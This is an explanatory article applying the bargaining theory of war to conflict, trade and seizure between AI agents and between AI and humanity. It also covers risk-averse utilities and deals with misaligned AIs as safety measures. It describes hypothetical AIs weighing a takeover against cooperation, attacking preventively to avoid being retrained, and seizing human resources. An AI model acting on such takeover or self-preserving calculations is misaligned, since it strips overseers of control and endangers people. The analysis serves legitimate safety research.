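# When AI agents with different goals cooperate, trade or attack first

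## The question and the bargaining model used to study it

Conflict between AI agents is a topic in AI safety that borrows most of its theory from the study of war. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it ranks higher. It is usually an AI system, but the theory treats a state, or humanity as a single party, in the same way. Powerful agents that want different things can agree to share resources, trade, or fight, and researchers study what determines which of these happens. Much of their work concerns cases in which an agent attacks because of what it expects a rival to do or become.

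Two misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, might well want different things. Agents that serve their owners perfectly can also have different goals if the owners disagree. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that giving every agent its own user's goals therefore does not prevent conflict. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome between agents with partly opposed interests in which one could be made better off without making another worse off. A ruined fishery or a lawsuit can count as conflict under that definition. The bargaining theory of war deals with a narrower case, in which an agent can try to take by force what it cannot get by agreement.

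### Two agents and a pool of computing power

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, dispute a pool of chips that both need and that no contract divides between them. A searches for mathematical proofs, B designs proteins, and neither values the other's work. If the pool has size 1 and A gets a share x, B gets the remaining 1 − x, so every peaceful settlement is a point on the line from 0 to 1. A wants x to be as high as possible, and B wants it to be as low as possible. Suppose also that each additional chip is worth as much to its holder as the last one.

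A and B can also fight, for example by breaking into each other's systems and shutting them down. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) worked out when two states disputing a territory would both prefer a settlement to a war, and the same reasoning applies to A and B.

1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B wins with probability 1 − p. The winner takes the whole pool and the loser gets nothing. An agent's power, in this model, is simply its chance of winning against a given opponent.
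2. Fighting costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, whoever wins. Both costs are greater than zero, in the same units as the pool.
3. A fight is therefore worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a to A, which comes to p − a.
4. By the same sum, a fight is worth 1 − p − b to B.
5. A prefers any share above p − a to fighting. B prefers conceding a share x to fighting as long as what remains, 1 − x, is more than 1 − p − b. Rearranged, that means any x below p + b.

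Both agents therefore prefer any share for A between p − a and p + b to fighting. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the combined cost of the fight, so a range exists whenever that cost is above zero. A change in p moves the range without changing its width.

Suppose A is somewhat stronger, with p = 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A fight is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A will accept any share above 0.5, and B will concede any share below 0.7, so both prefer a deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting.

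| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A peacefully holds 0.3 of the pool | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| A peacefully holds 0.6 of the pool | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| A and B fight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The costs a and b measure damage, such as wrecked hardware, relative to what each agent stands to gain. Fearon notes that two states with little to win from each other have high costs in this sense, even if neither expects much destruction. If A came to value the pool twice as much while the physical damage stayed the same, a would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. A would then demand a larger share, refusing anything below 0.55, though there would still be plenty of room for a deal.

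Other writers assume that fighting destroys part of the prize. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein models a conflict between humanity and a group of AI systems in which a fight destroys a fraction d of the resources and the winner takes what is left. With d = 0.2 and the same p = 0.6, a fight is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. The range for A's share then runs from 0.48 to 0.68. This range is as wide as before but has shifted slightly because the stronger agent now bears more of the expected loss.

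The model does not determine which division within the range the agents will agree on. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the economics of conflict, point out that giving each side a share equal to its chance of winning always leaves both better off than war. In the example, A would get 0.6 and B would get 0.4. This is a natural compromise, but an agent with a better bargaining position has no reason to settle for it. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will ask for just under 0.7, and if B can make the offer, it will leave A just over 0.5. If both simultaneously make demands they cannot withdraw, A may insist on 0.7 while B insists on 0.5. Those demands add up to 1.2, more than the whole pool, so the agents fight. They can therefore fail to avoid a fight because they disagree over how to divide the 0.2 of the pool that avoiding it would save.

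### Why a fight needs explaining

A and B are complete opponents over how to divide the chips peacefully, since each chip that A gains is a chip that B loses. Even goals this opposed don't make a fight inevitable. In the table, the two agents' payoffs add up to 1 under every peaceful division but only 0.8 after a fight, so both agents prefer some peaceful divisions to fighting.

Most historians and political scientists held that leaders chose many wars because they judged the likely gains worth the likely costs. Fearon answered that a war can look worthwhile to both sides beforehand and still be wasteful, because whatever the result, both would have done better to agree to it without fighting. Both sides know this before they start, so Fearon set out to explain what stops them from agreeing in advance.

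Suppose that A controls only 0.3 of the pool, as in the first row of the table. A can expect 0.5 from a fight, so attacking is better for A than leaving things as they are. This explains why A would demand a larger share, but not why it would attack, because a deal can leave both agents better off than fighting. B can expect only 0.3 from a fight. If B gives A another 0.25 of the pool, B keeps 0.45 and A ends up with 0.55. In general, an agent that holds much less than it could win by force has a reason to ask for more, and its rival has a reason to agree.

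Another common answer is that no authority keeps the peace between the two agents. For states this is the argument from anarchy, which Fearon traces to the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, that wars occur because nothing prevents them. The lack of a police force explains why A and B are able to fight, but not why they would choose an option that leaves them both worse off. In the basic model, the agents can keep a fair split without police. If they have settled on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, A gets 0.5 by breaking the deal and 0.6 by keeping it, while B gets 0.3 by breaking it and 0.4 by keeping it. Baliga and Sjöström call such a compromise self-enforcing, as long as neither side gains by striking first.

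The result rests on assumptions that deserve a closer look when the players are machines. Fearon assumed that p has one true value, even if the parties do not know it. If A and B each expect to win easily, there may be no division that looks acceptable to both, even though one exists that would leave both better off than fighting.

Fearon also assumed that the parties do not like gambling with the stakes, meaning that they like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Agents that dislike the gamble have a wider bargaining range than agents that are indifferent to it. The assumption seems reasonable for states, because a leader who keeps staking the whole country on a coin toss will soon lose it. There is no similar reason to expect it to hold for an AI, whose goals come from training. An agent that likes such gambles may refuse divisions that A and B would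 accept.

The model also assumes that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they like. Fearon doubted that truly indivisible issues cause many wars. States have sold each other territory (the United States bought Louisiana from France), and Mafia families have shared out construction contracts by lottery. AI agents can split computing power by the chip or by the hour, but sole control over a data centre's security system might be harder to divide.

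The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) concluded that the bargaining range is not empty even when the stakes are indivisible. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) adapts his argument to AI systems. Suppose A and B both trust a simulator of their war, and A wins 60 per cent of the simulated wars. They can run the simulator once and give the whole prize to the winner. Each agent has the same chance of getting everything as in a real war, and neither suffers the damage of fighting. The remaining problem is getting the loser to keep the agreement. If B loses the simulated war, it must choose between nothing and a real war worth 0.3 to it, so it will fight unless something binds it to the result.

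Finally, Fearon's model assumes that states behave rationally and act as single units. Real governments do neither, and Fearon said that leaders who start wars without suffering the losses themselves are an important part of the history. A single AI agent might fit the model better than a government does, or worse. Clifton warns that a system may run on a messy set of learned rules of thumb that no simple ranking of outcomes can describe, particularly if it was trained by an evolutionary method or humans take part in its decisions. The model is best read as a baseline for what agents would do if they were well informed, calculated correctly and could rely on each other. When a fight breaks out, one can then ask which of those conditions failed.

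### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

In the bargaining model, the agents fight when talks fail. But two agents may also have to decide at the same time whether to attack, without knowing each other's choice. Two games from game theory describe this situation, and they lead to very different conclusions. The payoffs below are Clifton's, with the two choices renamed to suit A and B. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher is better.

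The first game is the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A attacks | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A gets 0 by attacking and −1 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets −2 by attacking and −3 by holding back. A therefore does better by attacking whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both attack and get −2 each, although each would have got −1 if both had held back. Mutual attack is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Political scientists have often described arms races this way, since both countries would be better off disarmed but neither wants to disarm while the other builds weapons.

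The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, while each can catch a hare alone:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A attacks | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A prefers peace, which brings 3, to attacking a peaceful B, which brings 2. A attacks only to avoid holding back while B attacks. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both attack, and which one the agents reach depends on what they expect of each other. If q is A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back, holding back is worth 3q to A and attacking is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Holding back is therefore better when q is above one half. If A thinks B is even slightly more likely to attack than not, A attacks, even though both would have preferred peace.

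Clifton sorts such games by two quantities, greed and fear, which measure what an agent gains by attacking instead of holding back. Greed is the gain when its rival holds back, and fear is the gain when its rival attacks. Both equal 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, while in the Stag Hunt fear is still 1 but greed is −1. In the Stag Hunt, A therefore attacks only if it suspects that B will, so credible reassurance about B's intentions would be enough to prevent an attack. Reassurance doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because A would attack a peaceful B anyway.

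Researchers disagree about whether a Stag Hunt can lead to war. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would get stuck in a war this way when they could avoid it by talking. Baliga and Sjöström take the danger more seriously, for a reason they credit to Thomas Hobbes. Most parties may want peace, but some do not, and nobody can tell from outside which kind they are facing, because both kinds can easily say they want peace.

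When the pool is split 0.6 to 0.4 and moving first doesn't change an agent's chance of winning, A and B are in neither a Stag Hunt nor a Prisoner's Dilemma. There is no greed, because an agent that attacks a peaceful rival loses 0.1, and no fear, because an agent that waits for a rival's attack does no worse than if it had attacked as well. Both can appear once there is a first-strike advantage, meaning a rise in an agent's chance of winning from attacking before the other does. A small advantage creates fear and turns the situation into a Stag Hunt, and a large enough one adds greed and makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma.

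### Preemptive and preventive attack

An agent that would prefer peace may still attack because of what it expects from its rival. Baliga and Sjöström call a war preemptive if one side starts it to head off an immediate attack, and preventive if one side starts it to stop the balance of power from shifting against it in the longer term.

Suppose A detects B probing its defences and concludes that B will strike tonight. If A therefore strikes this afternoon, its attack is preemptive. This makes sense only if going first improves A's chances, since otherwise A could just as well wait to see whether B attacks. Now suppose B shows no sign of hostility but is about to bring a large new data centre online, which would cut A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3. If A strikes now for that reason, its attack is preventive. This can make sense even if A has no first-strike advantage and doesn't expect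 B ever to attack, because a stronger B could demand more of the pool. An attack is also preventive if A fears that B will become more hostile later, for instance because B's developers plan to retrain it with other goals.

Preemptive and preventive motives can be hard to tell apart, as the outbreak of war in 1914 shows. Baliga and Sjöström cite it as the usual example of preemption, in which each power mobilised because it feared that waiting would let the enemy land the first decisive blow. Fearon, however, argued that the advantage of striking first became a concern only late in July, whereas German leaders had worried about the growth of Russian military power for much longer, which made them readier to risk a war. He thought preventive motives were more common than preemptive ones in history generally.

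Writers on AI do not always use these terms in the same way. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on AI systems with broad abilities at or above human level, Clifton calls an attack on a country that will soon become much more powerful "preemptive". The literature on war usually calls such an attack "preventive".

### How the ideas reached the study of AI

The economist Thomas Schelling did most to bring game theory into the study of conflict. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he treated disputes between states as bargaining, in which each side wants a larger share but both lose if the talks collapse. He also described how two parties can drive each other towards war through what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. By the 1990s, later writers had added many more explanations of war, but these were poorly organised. Fearon tested each explanation by asking whether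 it explained why the two sides failed to find a bargain that both preferred to war.

In an early application to AI, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) asked when an AI unsure whether it could defeat humanity would do better to cooperate. Work on conflict among AI systems themselves picked up around 2020. In January of that year the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published an agenda in which Clifton took up Fearon's explanations of war and asked how they would change for machines that can rewrite themselves, build successors and inspect one another's workings. Fearon gave a talk that same year at a workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) cites the talk. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues still named uncertainty about the other side and the inability to commit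 to peace as two major causes of costly conflict, citing Fearon among others.

The theory of conflict between AI agents is mostly the theory of conflict between states, applied to new players. The arithmetic of the bargaining range still holds, because it does not depend on whether A is a government or a program. The evidence is harder to apply, because Fearon's claims about how often leaders think in a certain way, or how often a certain motive appears in the record, are about human leaders, and there is no comparable record for powerful AI agents.

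### How rational agents can still end up worse off

If a bargaining range nearly always exists, fights between capable agents must come from a failure to agree on a deal within it or to keep that deal. Fearon thought two problems could explain wars between rational states: private information that the parties have a reason to misrepresent, and the inability to commit to a deal. Clifton extended this into a classification for AI systems and argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, it covers every way agents who maximise expected value can reach an outcome they all like less than some alternative.

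The fullest version of the classification has some minor entries. Agents may dispute something indivisible and have no means of drawing lots for it. They may settle into the worse equilibrium of a game like the Stag Hunt, each attacking because it correctly expects the other to attack. Or an agent may refuse to cooperate because it suspects that its rival punishes cooperators, which Clifton considers possible in logic and unlikely in fact. The entries that carry the weight are these:

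- Private information. Each agent knows things about its own strength or its willingness to fight that the other does not, and has a reason to hide or exaggerate them. A may then gamble that B will give in, and find out too late that B won't.
- Inability to commit. There is an agreement that would suit everyone, but some party would later gain by breaking it, and the others know this in advance.
- Miscoordination. Peaceful settlements are available and the agents fail to arrive at the same one, as when A has bound itself to take 0.7 of the pool and B has bound itself to take 0.5. Hammond and colleagues use the same word for something else, a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal.
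- Preferences that favour conflict. An agent that enjoys risk or takes satisfaction in its rival's losses finds fewer settlements better than fighting, which makes each of the other failures more likely. In the extreme case of pure spite, there may be no settlement at all that both sides prefer to a fight.

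## How the content of an agent's values changes what it will accept

The bargaining range between A and B came entirely from the cost of fighting. Both wanted the same chips, an extra chip was always worth the same to them, and neither cared what happened to the other. Agents with other values have different ranges, and some have none.

### Competing, compatible and opposed goals

Two agents with different goals can still need the same resources. For example, an agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to design proteins both need computer chips, so they compete for them.

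Their needs may also differ. Suppose A and B share an asteroid that holds 100 tonnes of silicon and 100 tonnes of carbon. A wants silicon for processors and B wants carbon for proteins. Each values a tonne of the material it wants at 1 and a tonne of the other at 0.2. If they split both materials evenly, each gets 50 tonnes of both, worth 50 + 10 = 60 to it. If A takes all the silicon and B all the carbon, each gets 100. If they instead fought for the whole asteroid at even odds, the winner would get 120, so the fight would be worth 60 to each on average. Both would therefore much prefer the exchange, even if fighting destroyed nothing.

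In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, and he eats meat because he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither would have made the change without it.

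Ord's traders are people, but the argument applies to any parties who care how the world turns out and don't mind who brings the result about. An AI could have such goals. If A wants proofs found and doesn't care who finds them, B can fulfil its side of a trade with A by running a proof search on its own chips when they would otherwise be idle.

Agents can trade even when their goals directly oppose each other. Ord imagines that Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so both people do better by sending the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. This can be true even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then value the two opposed gifts together as much as $500 for their own side, so they should still trade as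 long as each values a dollar to Oxfam more than 25 cents to their own side. Similarly, if one AI builds structures and another spends equal effort dismantling them, both could stop and use the effort elsewhere.

Two agents, A and B, can make a deal only if there is an outcome they both prefer to having no deal. If A ranks all outcomes in exactly the opposite order to B, no such outcome exists, and B will refuse anything that A would accept.

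Ord also describes ways such trades can go wrong. Victoria has to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, which even Paul may not know. And someone who cares nothing for animals might start eating meat hoping to be paid to stop. Ord doubts that this would make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers they believed were doing harm. The problem looks more serious between powerful AIs. B could start building things A hates just to be paid to stop, and it would have a reason to try this unless A was known for refusing such payments.

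### How the utility curve moves the range

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. If an agent values getting the whole pool at 1 and getting nothing at 0, a 0.6 chance of winning everything is worth 0.6 to it, ignoring anything it loses in trying to win. The smallest share it will accept is the one it values at 0.6, which depends on how its utility rises as it gets more.

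An agent whose utility from a share x is √x values the first chips most. It will settle for a share of 0.36, which gives it a utility of 0.6. An agent with utility x needs a share of 0.6 to reach the same utility. An agent with utility x² values each extra chip more than the last and needs about 0.77. The shape of the utility function also describes the agent's attitude to risk. Given a choice between half the pool for certain and a coin toss for all of it, the √x agent prefers the half and the x² agent prefers the coin toss.

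The table gives the smallest shares that A and B will accept if both have the same curve and A wins 60 per cent of fights.

| Utility from a share x | A needs | B needs | Pool left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| x | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| x² | 0.77 | 0.63 | −0.41 |

Two agents with utility √x have almost half the pool to bargain over even when fighting itself does them no harm. Two agents with utility x² together demand about 1.41 times the pool, so no division suits both. They could agree on a division only if fighting did each of them harm worth at least 0.24, nearly a quarter of the value of total victory. For agents with linear utility, any harm above zero is enough.

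A cautious agent is at a disadvantage when it bargains with a risk-seeking one. If A's utility is √x and B's is x², A needs at least 0.36 of the pool and B needs at least 0.63, so they can agree only if A takes between 0.36 and 0.37. Any deal therefore gives A little more than a third of the pool, even though A would win most fights.

An AI can have one of these curves without having feelings about risk. If A's goal is to prove a fixed list of theorems, extra chips become less valuable as the list gets shorter. If its goal is a single huge computation that needs nearly the whole pool, a half share is nearly worthless, so the gamble looks good.

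### Lotteries and indivisible goods

Two x² agents can still avoid a fight by drawing lots for the whole pool, with a 0.6 chance for A and 0.4 for B. The draw gives each agent the same chance of getting the pool as a fight would, without wasting resources on fighting, so both do better than they would by fighting. Powell proposed the same solution for goods that can't be divided, such as the holy site that two countries claim in Clifton's example. As before, something has to bind the loser to the result.

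This difficulty is worse for agents that like gambles. Agents with linear utility could divide the pool into hundredths and draw lots for each one. A would end up with about 0.6 of the pool, and neither agent would be likely to fall far enough behind its expected share at any stage to make fighting attractive. The x² agents gain almost nothing from this method, because a near-certain 0.6 is worth only about 0.36 to A. They need a single draw for the whole pool, which leaves the loser with nothing and the strongest possible reason to break the agreement.

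A side payment is often better than a lottery. Ord considers two people who would achieve much more on a Sunday afternoon by working together, though each would rather work alone than join the other's project. If they face this choice every week, they can take turns. If they face it only once, they can toss a coin, or one can join the other's project in return for a donation to a charity of their choice. In Ord's analysis, the donation leaves both better off than the coin toss would, unless the payment's value falls off steeply as it grows. Similarly, A could take sole control of a data centre's security system and compensate B with extra chips. B should accept only if A can't use that control to take the chips back.

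### AIs whose wants are cheap to satisfy

In a 2010 paper, Shulman considered an AI that can't be sure of defeating humanity and must choose between cooperating and attacking. If it values success at S, failure at F and cooperation at C, and would succeed with probability p, it attacks when pS + (1 − p)F is greater than C. A weaker AI is less likely to win, so it has less reason to attack. Shulman proposed building AIs whose demands for resources people could easily satisfy, in case nobody managed to build reliably safe ones. He also proposed credible commitments that would narrow the gap between what such an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

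In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on work that was mostly Shulman's, Salamon imagines an AI with an 80 per cent chance of taking over the universe and a 20 per cent chance that humans will catch it and shut it down. If the AI values takeover at 1 and shutdown at 0, it attacks unless it values cooperation at more than 0.8.

Whether humans can offer that much depends on the goal. Salamon considers AIs that want copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the maximum, the AI prefers that trillionth for certain to a 10 per cent chance of everything, but if it needs the whole universe, it prefers the gamble. Salamon suggests that an AI whose maximum is far beyond what the known universe could hold would care mostly about the tiny chance that strange physics makes vastly more resources available, and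 would use its resources for experiments. Doubling those resources would not double its chance of a discovery, so, like the AI with a small maximum, it might be fairly averse to risk. This conclusion is weaker than the argument about small maximums because it rests on a guess about how the chance of a discovery grows with resources.

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 develop the idea. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research group Forethought, recommends training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before, with the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This utility can never exceed 1, so a 50 per cent chance of ruling the universe is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating, it cooperates when 0.51 × u(w) is greater than 0.5, and a payment of about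 $394 is enough. An AI that valued every extra dollar equally would want more than half the universe, even if it trusted the promise completely.

The size of the payment matters much less than the AI's chances of being paid and of winning if it attacks. If the AI thought its chance of being paid was 49 per cent, no sum would persuade it. An AI that is nearly certain to win will therefore attack anyway, so the scheme is for AIs that still face a real chance of failure. The exact shape of the utility curve also matters less. With 0.000001 in place of 0.01, the AI would be almost indifferent to risk in gambles over a thousand dollars, and its price would rise to about $3.94 million, which could still be a bargain for the labour of a very capable system. But an AI that is too risk-averse might steal $10 with near certainty instead of waiting for a larger but less certain wage.

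Developers can't safely rehearse a takeover, so they would have to train the AI on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to large ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to choose cautiously when little was at stake, then tested it on gambles with astronomically high stakes. The caution carried over substantially but imperfectly. This is encouraging, but a small model choosing between gambles is very different from a capable AI with a real opportunity to seize power.

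Another objection is that an AI with this utility curve is extremely afraid of bad outcomes. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes one that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. To avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red paperclips, it would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue ones. The proposal's answer is that such an AI also cares a great deal about making a catastrophe less severe, and can spend its wages on that. Even so, a rival that could credibly threaten to make red paperclips would have a lot of leverage over it. There is also an argument for building AIs that would attempt a takeover even with little chance of success, because a failed attempt would be a clearer warning than anything an AI disclosed in a deal, but one of those attempts might succeed.

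*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, focuses on deals with misaligned AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over, because a stronger one might demand a substantial share of control over the future. Redwood's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes satisfying wants that an AI may already have. If an AI wants a high score from a grader, developers lose almost nothing by giving it one, on the condition that they haven't caught the AI undermining them. The essay compares this to the way stable societies make sure people can eat without stealing, since most people would steal food if they had to.

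It is hard to find out what an AI wants. In the essay's trial of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences, and in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. Satisfying the wants that are easy to meet could also backfire. If an AI cares mostly about its score and slightly about gaining power, then once it has the score, its desire for power will determine what it does next.

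In all these proposals, humans pay an AI. They apply to two AIs only if making a deal is safer than fighting. A hostile rival lowers the chance that an agent will keep what it gains by cooperating, and once that chance falls below its chance of winning a fight, the $394 calculation fails however much is offered. If A expects B to attack next month whatever they agree today, keeping the peace is a gamble, and a cautious A may attack first to avoid it.

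But caution does make an agent harder to recruit. In the example from *Risk-Averse AIs*, an outsider promises the AI the whole universe, and the AI thinks there is a 50 per cent chance the outsider will keep that promise. It still prefers a 51 per cent chance of getting $394 from its developers.

### Spite and unforgivingness

So far neither agent has cared how the other fares. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own satisfaction. It might want to harm everyone, only members of a certain group, or only those it thinks have wronged it. Punishing a rival only to deter future attacks doesn't count as spite.

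Spite narrows the range of deals both sides will accept, because a fight hurts a spiteful agent less when it also hurts the other side. In the original example, A wins 60 per cent of fights and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Suppose A subtracts from its own payoff some fraction s of whatever B gets. A peaceful share x is then worth x − s(1 − x) to A, and a fight is worth 0.5 − 0.3s. With s = 0, A accepts anything above 0.5, as before. With s = 0.5 it needs about 0.57, and with s = 1 it needs 0.6.

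If both agents are spiteful with s = 0.5, the range shrinks to a third of its original width, from about 0.57 to 0.63. At s = 1 it disappears, because each agent values a loss to its rival as much as an equal gain for itself, so they have no shared interest even in avoiding damage. One agent can eliminate the range alone if it cares only about harming the other. If A were such an agent, it would need more than 0.7 of the pool, and B would rather fight than concede that much.

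Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept anything but their preferred deal. Two such agents that prefer different deals will fight as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to make one. Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely.

Training that rewards relative performance might accidentally make an AI spiteful. Suppose two agents compete in a simulated market and the developers keep whichever scores higher. A is on course to score 5 and B to score 6. If A gives up one point to reduce B's score by three, A wins 4 to 3, despite scoring less than it would have otherwise. After many such rounds, the surviving agents may have learned to value harming their rivals for its own sake. Clifton compares this to the pressures that some evolutionary theorists think produced spite in animals.

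Macé and colleagues suggest other ways that spite and similar tendencies could arise in AI agents. Spite can benefit an agent by changing how its rivals behave. In the example, a B that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer has to give A just over 0.6 if it knows that A is spiteful with s = 1, but just over 0.5 otherwise. An AI that learns from people may copy their vengefulness, or negotiators' common mistake of overestimating how much their interests conflict. Training may also fail to correct excessive punishment. If every agent cooperates because one betrayal would bring permanent retaliation, the retaliation never happens during training, so the agents don't learn that it is too harsh.

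These arguments concern what training could do, and there is little evidence yet of how often it does so. Language models have so far shown something closer to the opposite of spite. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) asked models to divide sums between themselves and another party, and most favoured equal splits. The researchers estimated that the models disliked inequality more than people usually do in similar experiments. An agent with that preference has an extra reason to avoid a winner-takes-all fight, which ends in the most unequal division possible. But changing the wording of the task, such as by hiding its social context, reliably changed the models' choices, so the preference may not hold in a real dispute.

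Developers could reduce the pressure towards spite by selecting agents on their absolute scores, replacing some zero-sum games in training, and filtering out examples of pointless revenge. They would still want an AI to punish betrayal sometimes, and Macé and colleagues say developers will need better tests to tell justified punishment from spite. A less spiteful AI may also get worse deals, as A does when its minimum falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Macé and colleagues expect this loss to be small, partly because rivals often won't know how spiteful an AI is. That reason would no longer hold if AIs could inspect one another's workings.

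## Trade or seizure when power is unequal

Agents can trade because they value different things, as in Ord's moral trade. Agents that want exactly the same things can also trade if they are good at different tasks. A strong agent then has a reason not to attack a weak one, because a fight would end the trade.

In the bargaining model, suppose peace also gives A gains from trade worth g, on top of its share x of the pool. Peace is worth x + g to A and a fight is worth p − a, so B can keep up to (1 − p) + a + g before A would rather fight. This limit is B's chance of winning, plus the damage A would suffer by fighting, plus the gains from trade A would lose. If A wins 95 per cent of fights and loses 0.02 by fighting, B can keep 0.07 of the pool. If A also gains 0.1 from trading with B, B can keep 0.17. Much of the disagreement about powerful AI is over how large g would be.

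### Comparative advantage

An agent has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less by doing it than others would. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this with a human and a much more efficient AI.

| | Energy the human needs | Energy the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| One hamburger | 10,000 joules | 5 joules |
| One cat video | 10,000 joules | 20 joules |

The AI uses less energy than the human to make either a hamburger or a video. But a video takes the AI as much energy as four hamburgers, while it takes the human only as much as one. Suppose the human makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers. Both are better off, because the human has spent 10,000 joules to get hamburgers that would otherwise have taken 20,000, and the AI has spent 10 joules to get a video that would otherwise have taken 20.

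In the same example, this does little to protect the human. The AI saves 10 joules by trading, but with the human's 10,000 joules it could make 500 videos, so it does better to take the energy unless taking it uses more than 9,990 joules. The same is true with other numbers as long as the AI needs less energy than the human for every task. It can then make more from each joule than the human can, so the human's energy is worth more to it than anything the human could make with that energy.

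Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, raised this objection in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was answering people who think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose very little by leaving a gap. Yudkowsky pointed out that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that being rich doesn't make Arnault give $77 to whoever asks.

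An AI that would lose little by leaving people their sunlight has reason to do so only if it cares about them at least a little or they can trade something for it. They would have to use the sunlight to make something worth more to the AI than what it could make from the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. Horses could still work after the car arrived, but their work didn't always cover the cost of their hay. Europeans who reached America did not always gain more from trading with the people there than from taking their land.

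*On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly argues that comparative advantage does nothing to keep wages above the cost of staying alive. *AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people are unlikely to be replaced as horses were, because they are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and can become more productive by specialising and trading with them. It still accepts that having work doesn't guarantee having enough to eat.

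Yudkowsky also assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the light it could get. An AI with modest wants might not try to take it all, but he expects companies to keep building AIs that work hard on difficult problems, because those are more profitable. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a tireless successor to do its work.

### What seizure costs the stronger side

In the hamburger example, only energy was scarce. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at everything. If energy is scarce, it does best to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. If specialised computer chips are scarce instead, people use almost nothing that it needs. It then gains by paying them in energy or vaccine formulas to look after its servers, which frees its chips for finding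 primes. This trade could continue however capable the AI became, since there are infinitely many primes and more chips would always help.

Fighting also causes losses, partly because the losing side can destroy what the winner wants. Retreating armies have burned their own crops, and Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could build a system that would ruin resources valuable to an AI if it took over. This would raise *a*, the damage that fighting does to the stronger side. The system would deter only an AI that knew about it and couldn't disable it first.

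A stronger agent may also have a reputation to protect. Suppose A has nine other trading partners, each worth 0.1 to it. After robbing B, A loses another 0.9 if all nine stop trading with it, and nothing more if they all continue. They have a reason to stop only if they find out about the robbery and think A might do the same to them, so AIs that A can't easily rob might keep trading with it even after watching it rob humans. An AI that expects to be weaker than later AIs might also want a general rule against robbing the weak, but following the rule now doesn't give those later AIs a reason to follow it.

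### When theft destroys future income

A thief who takes everything may have less to take next year. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) builds a series of models on this idea. In them, an AI that gives no weight to human welfare wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. The models use only the ranking of the payoffs, so the numbers below are illustrations.

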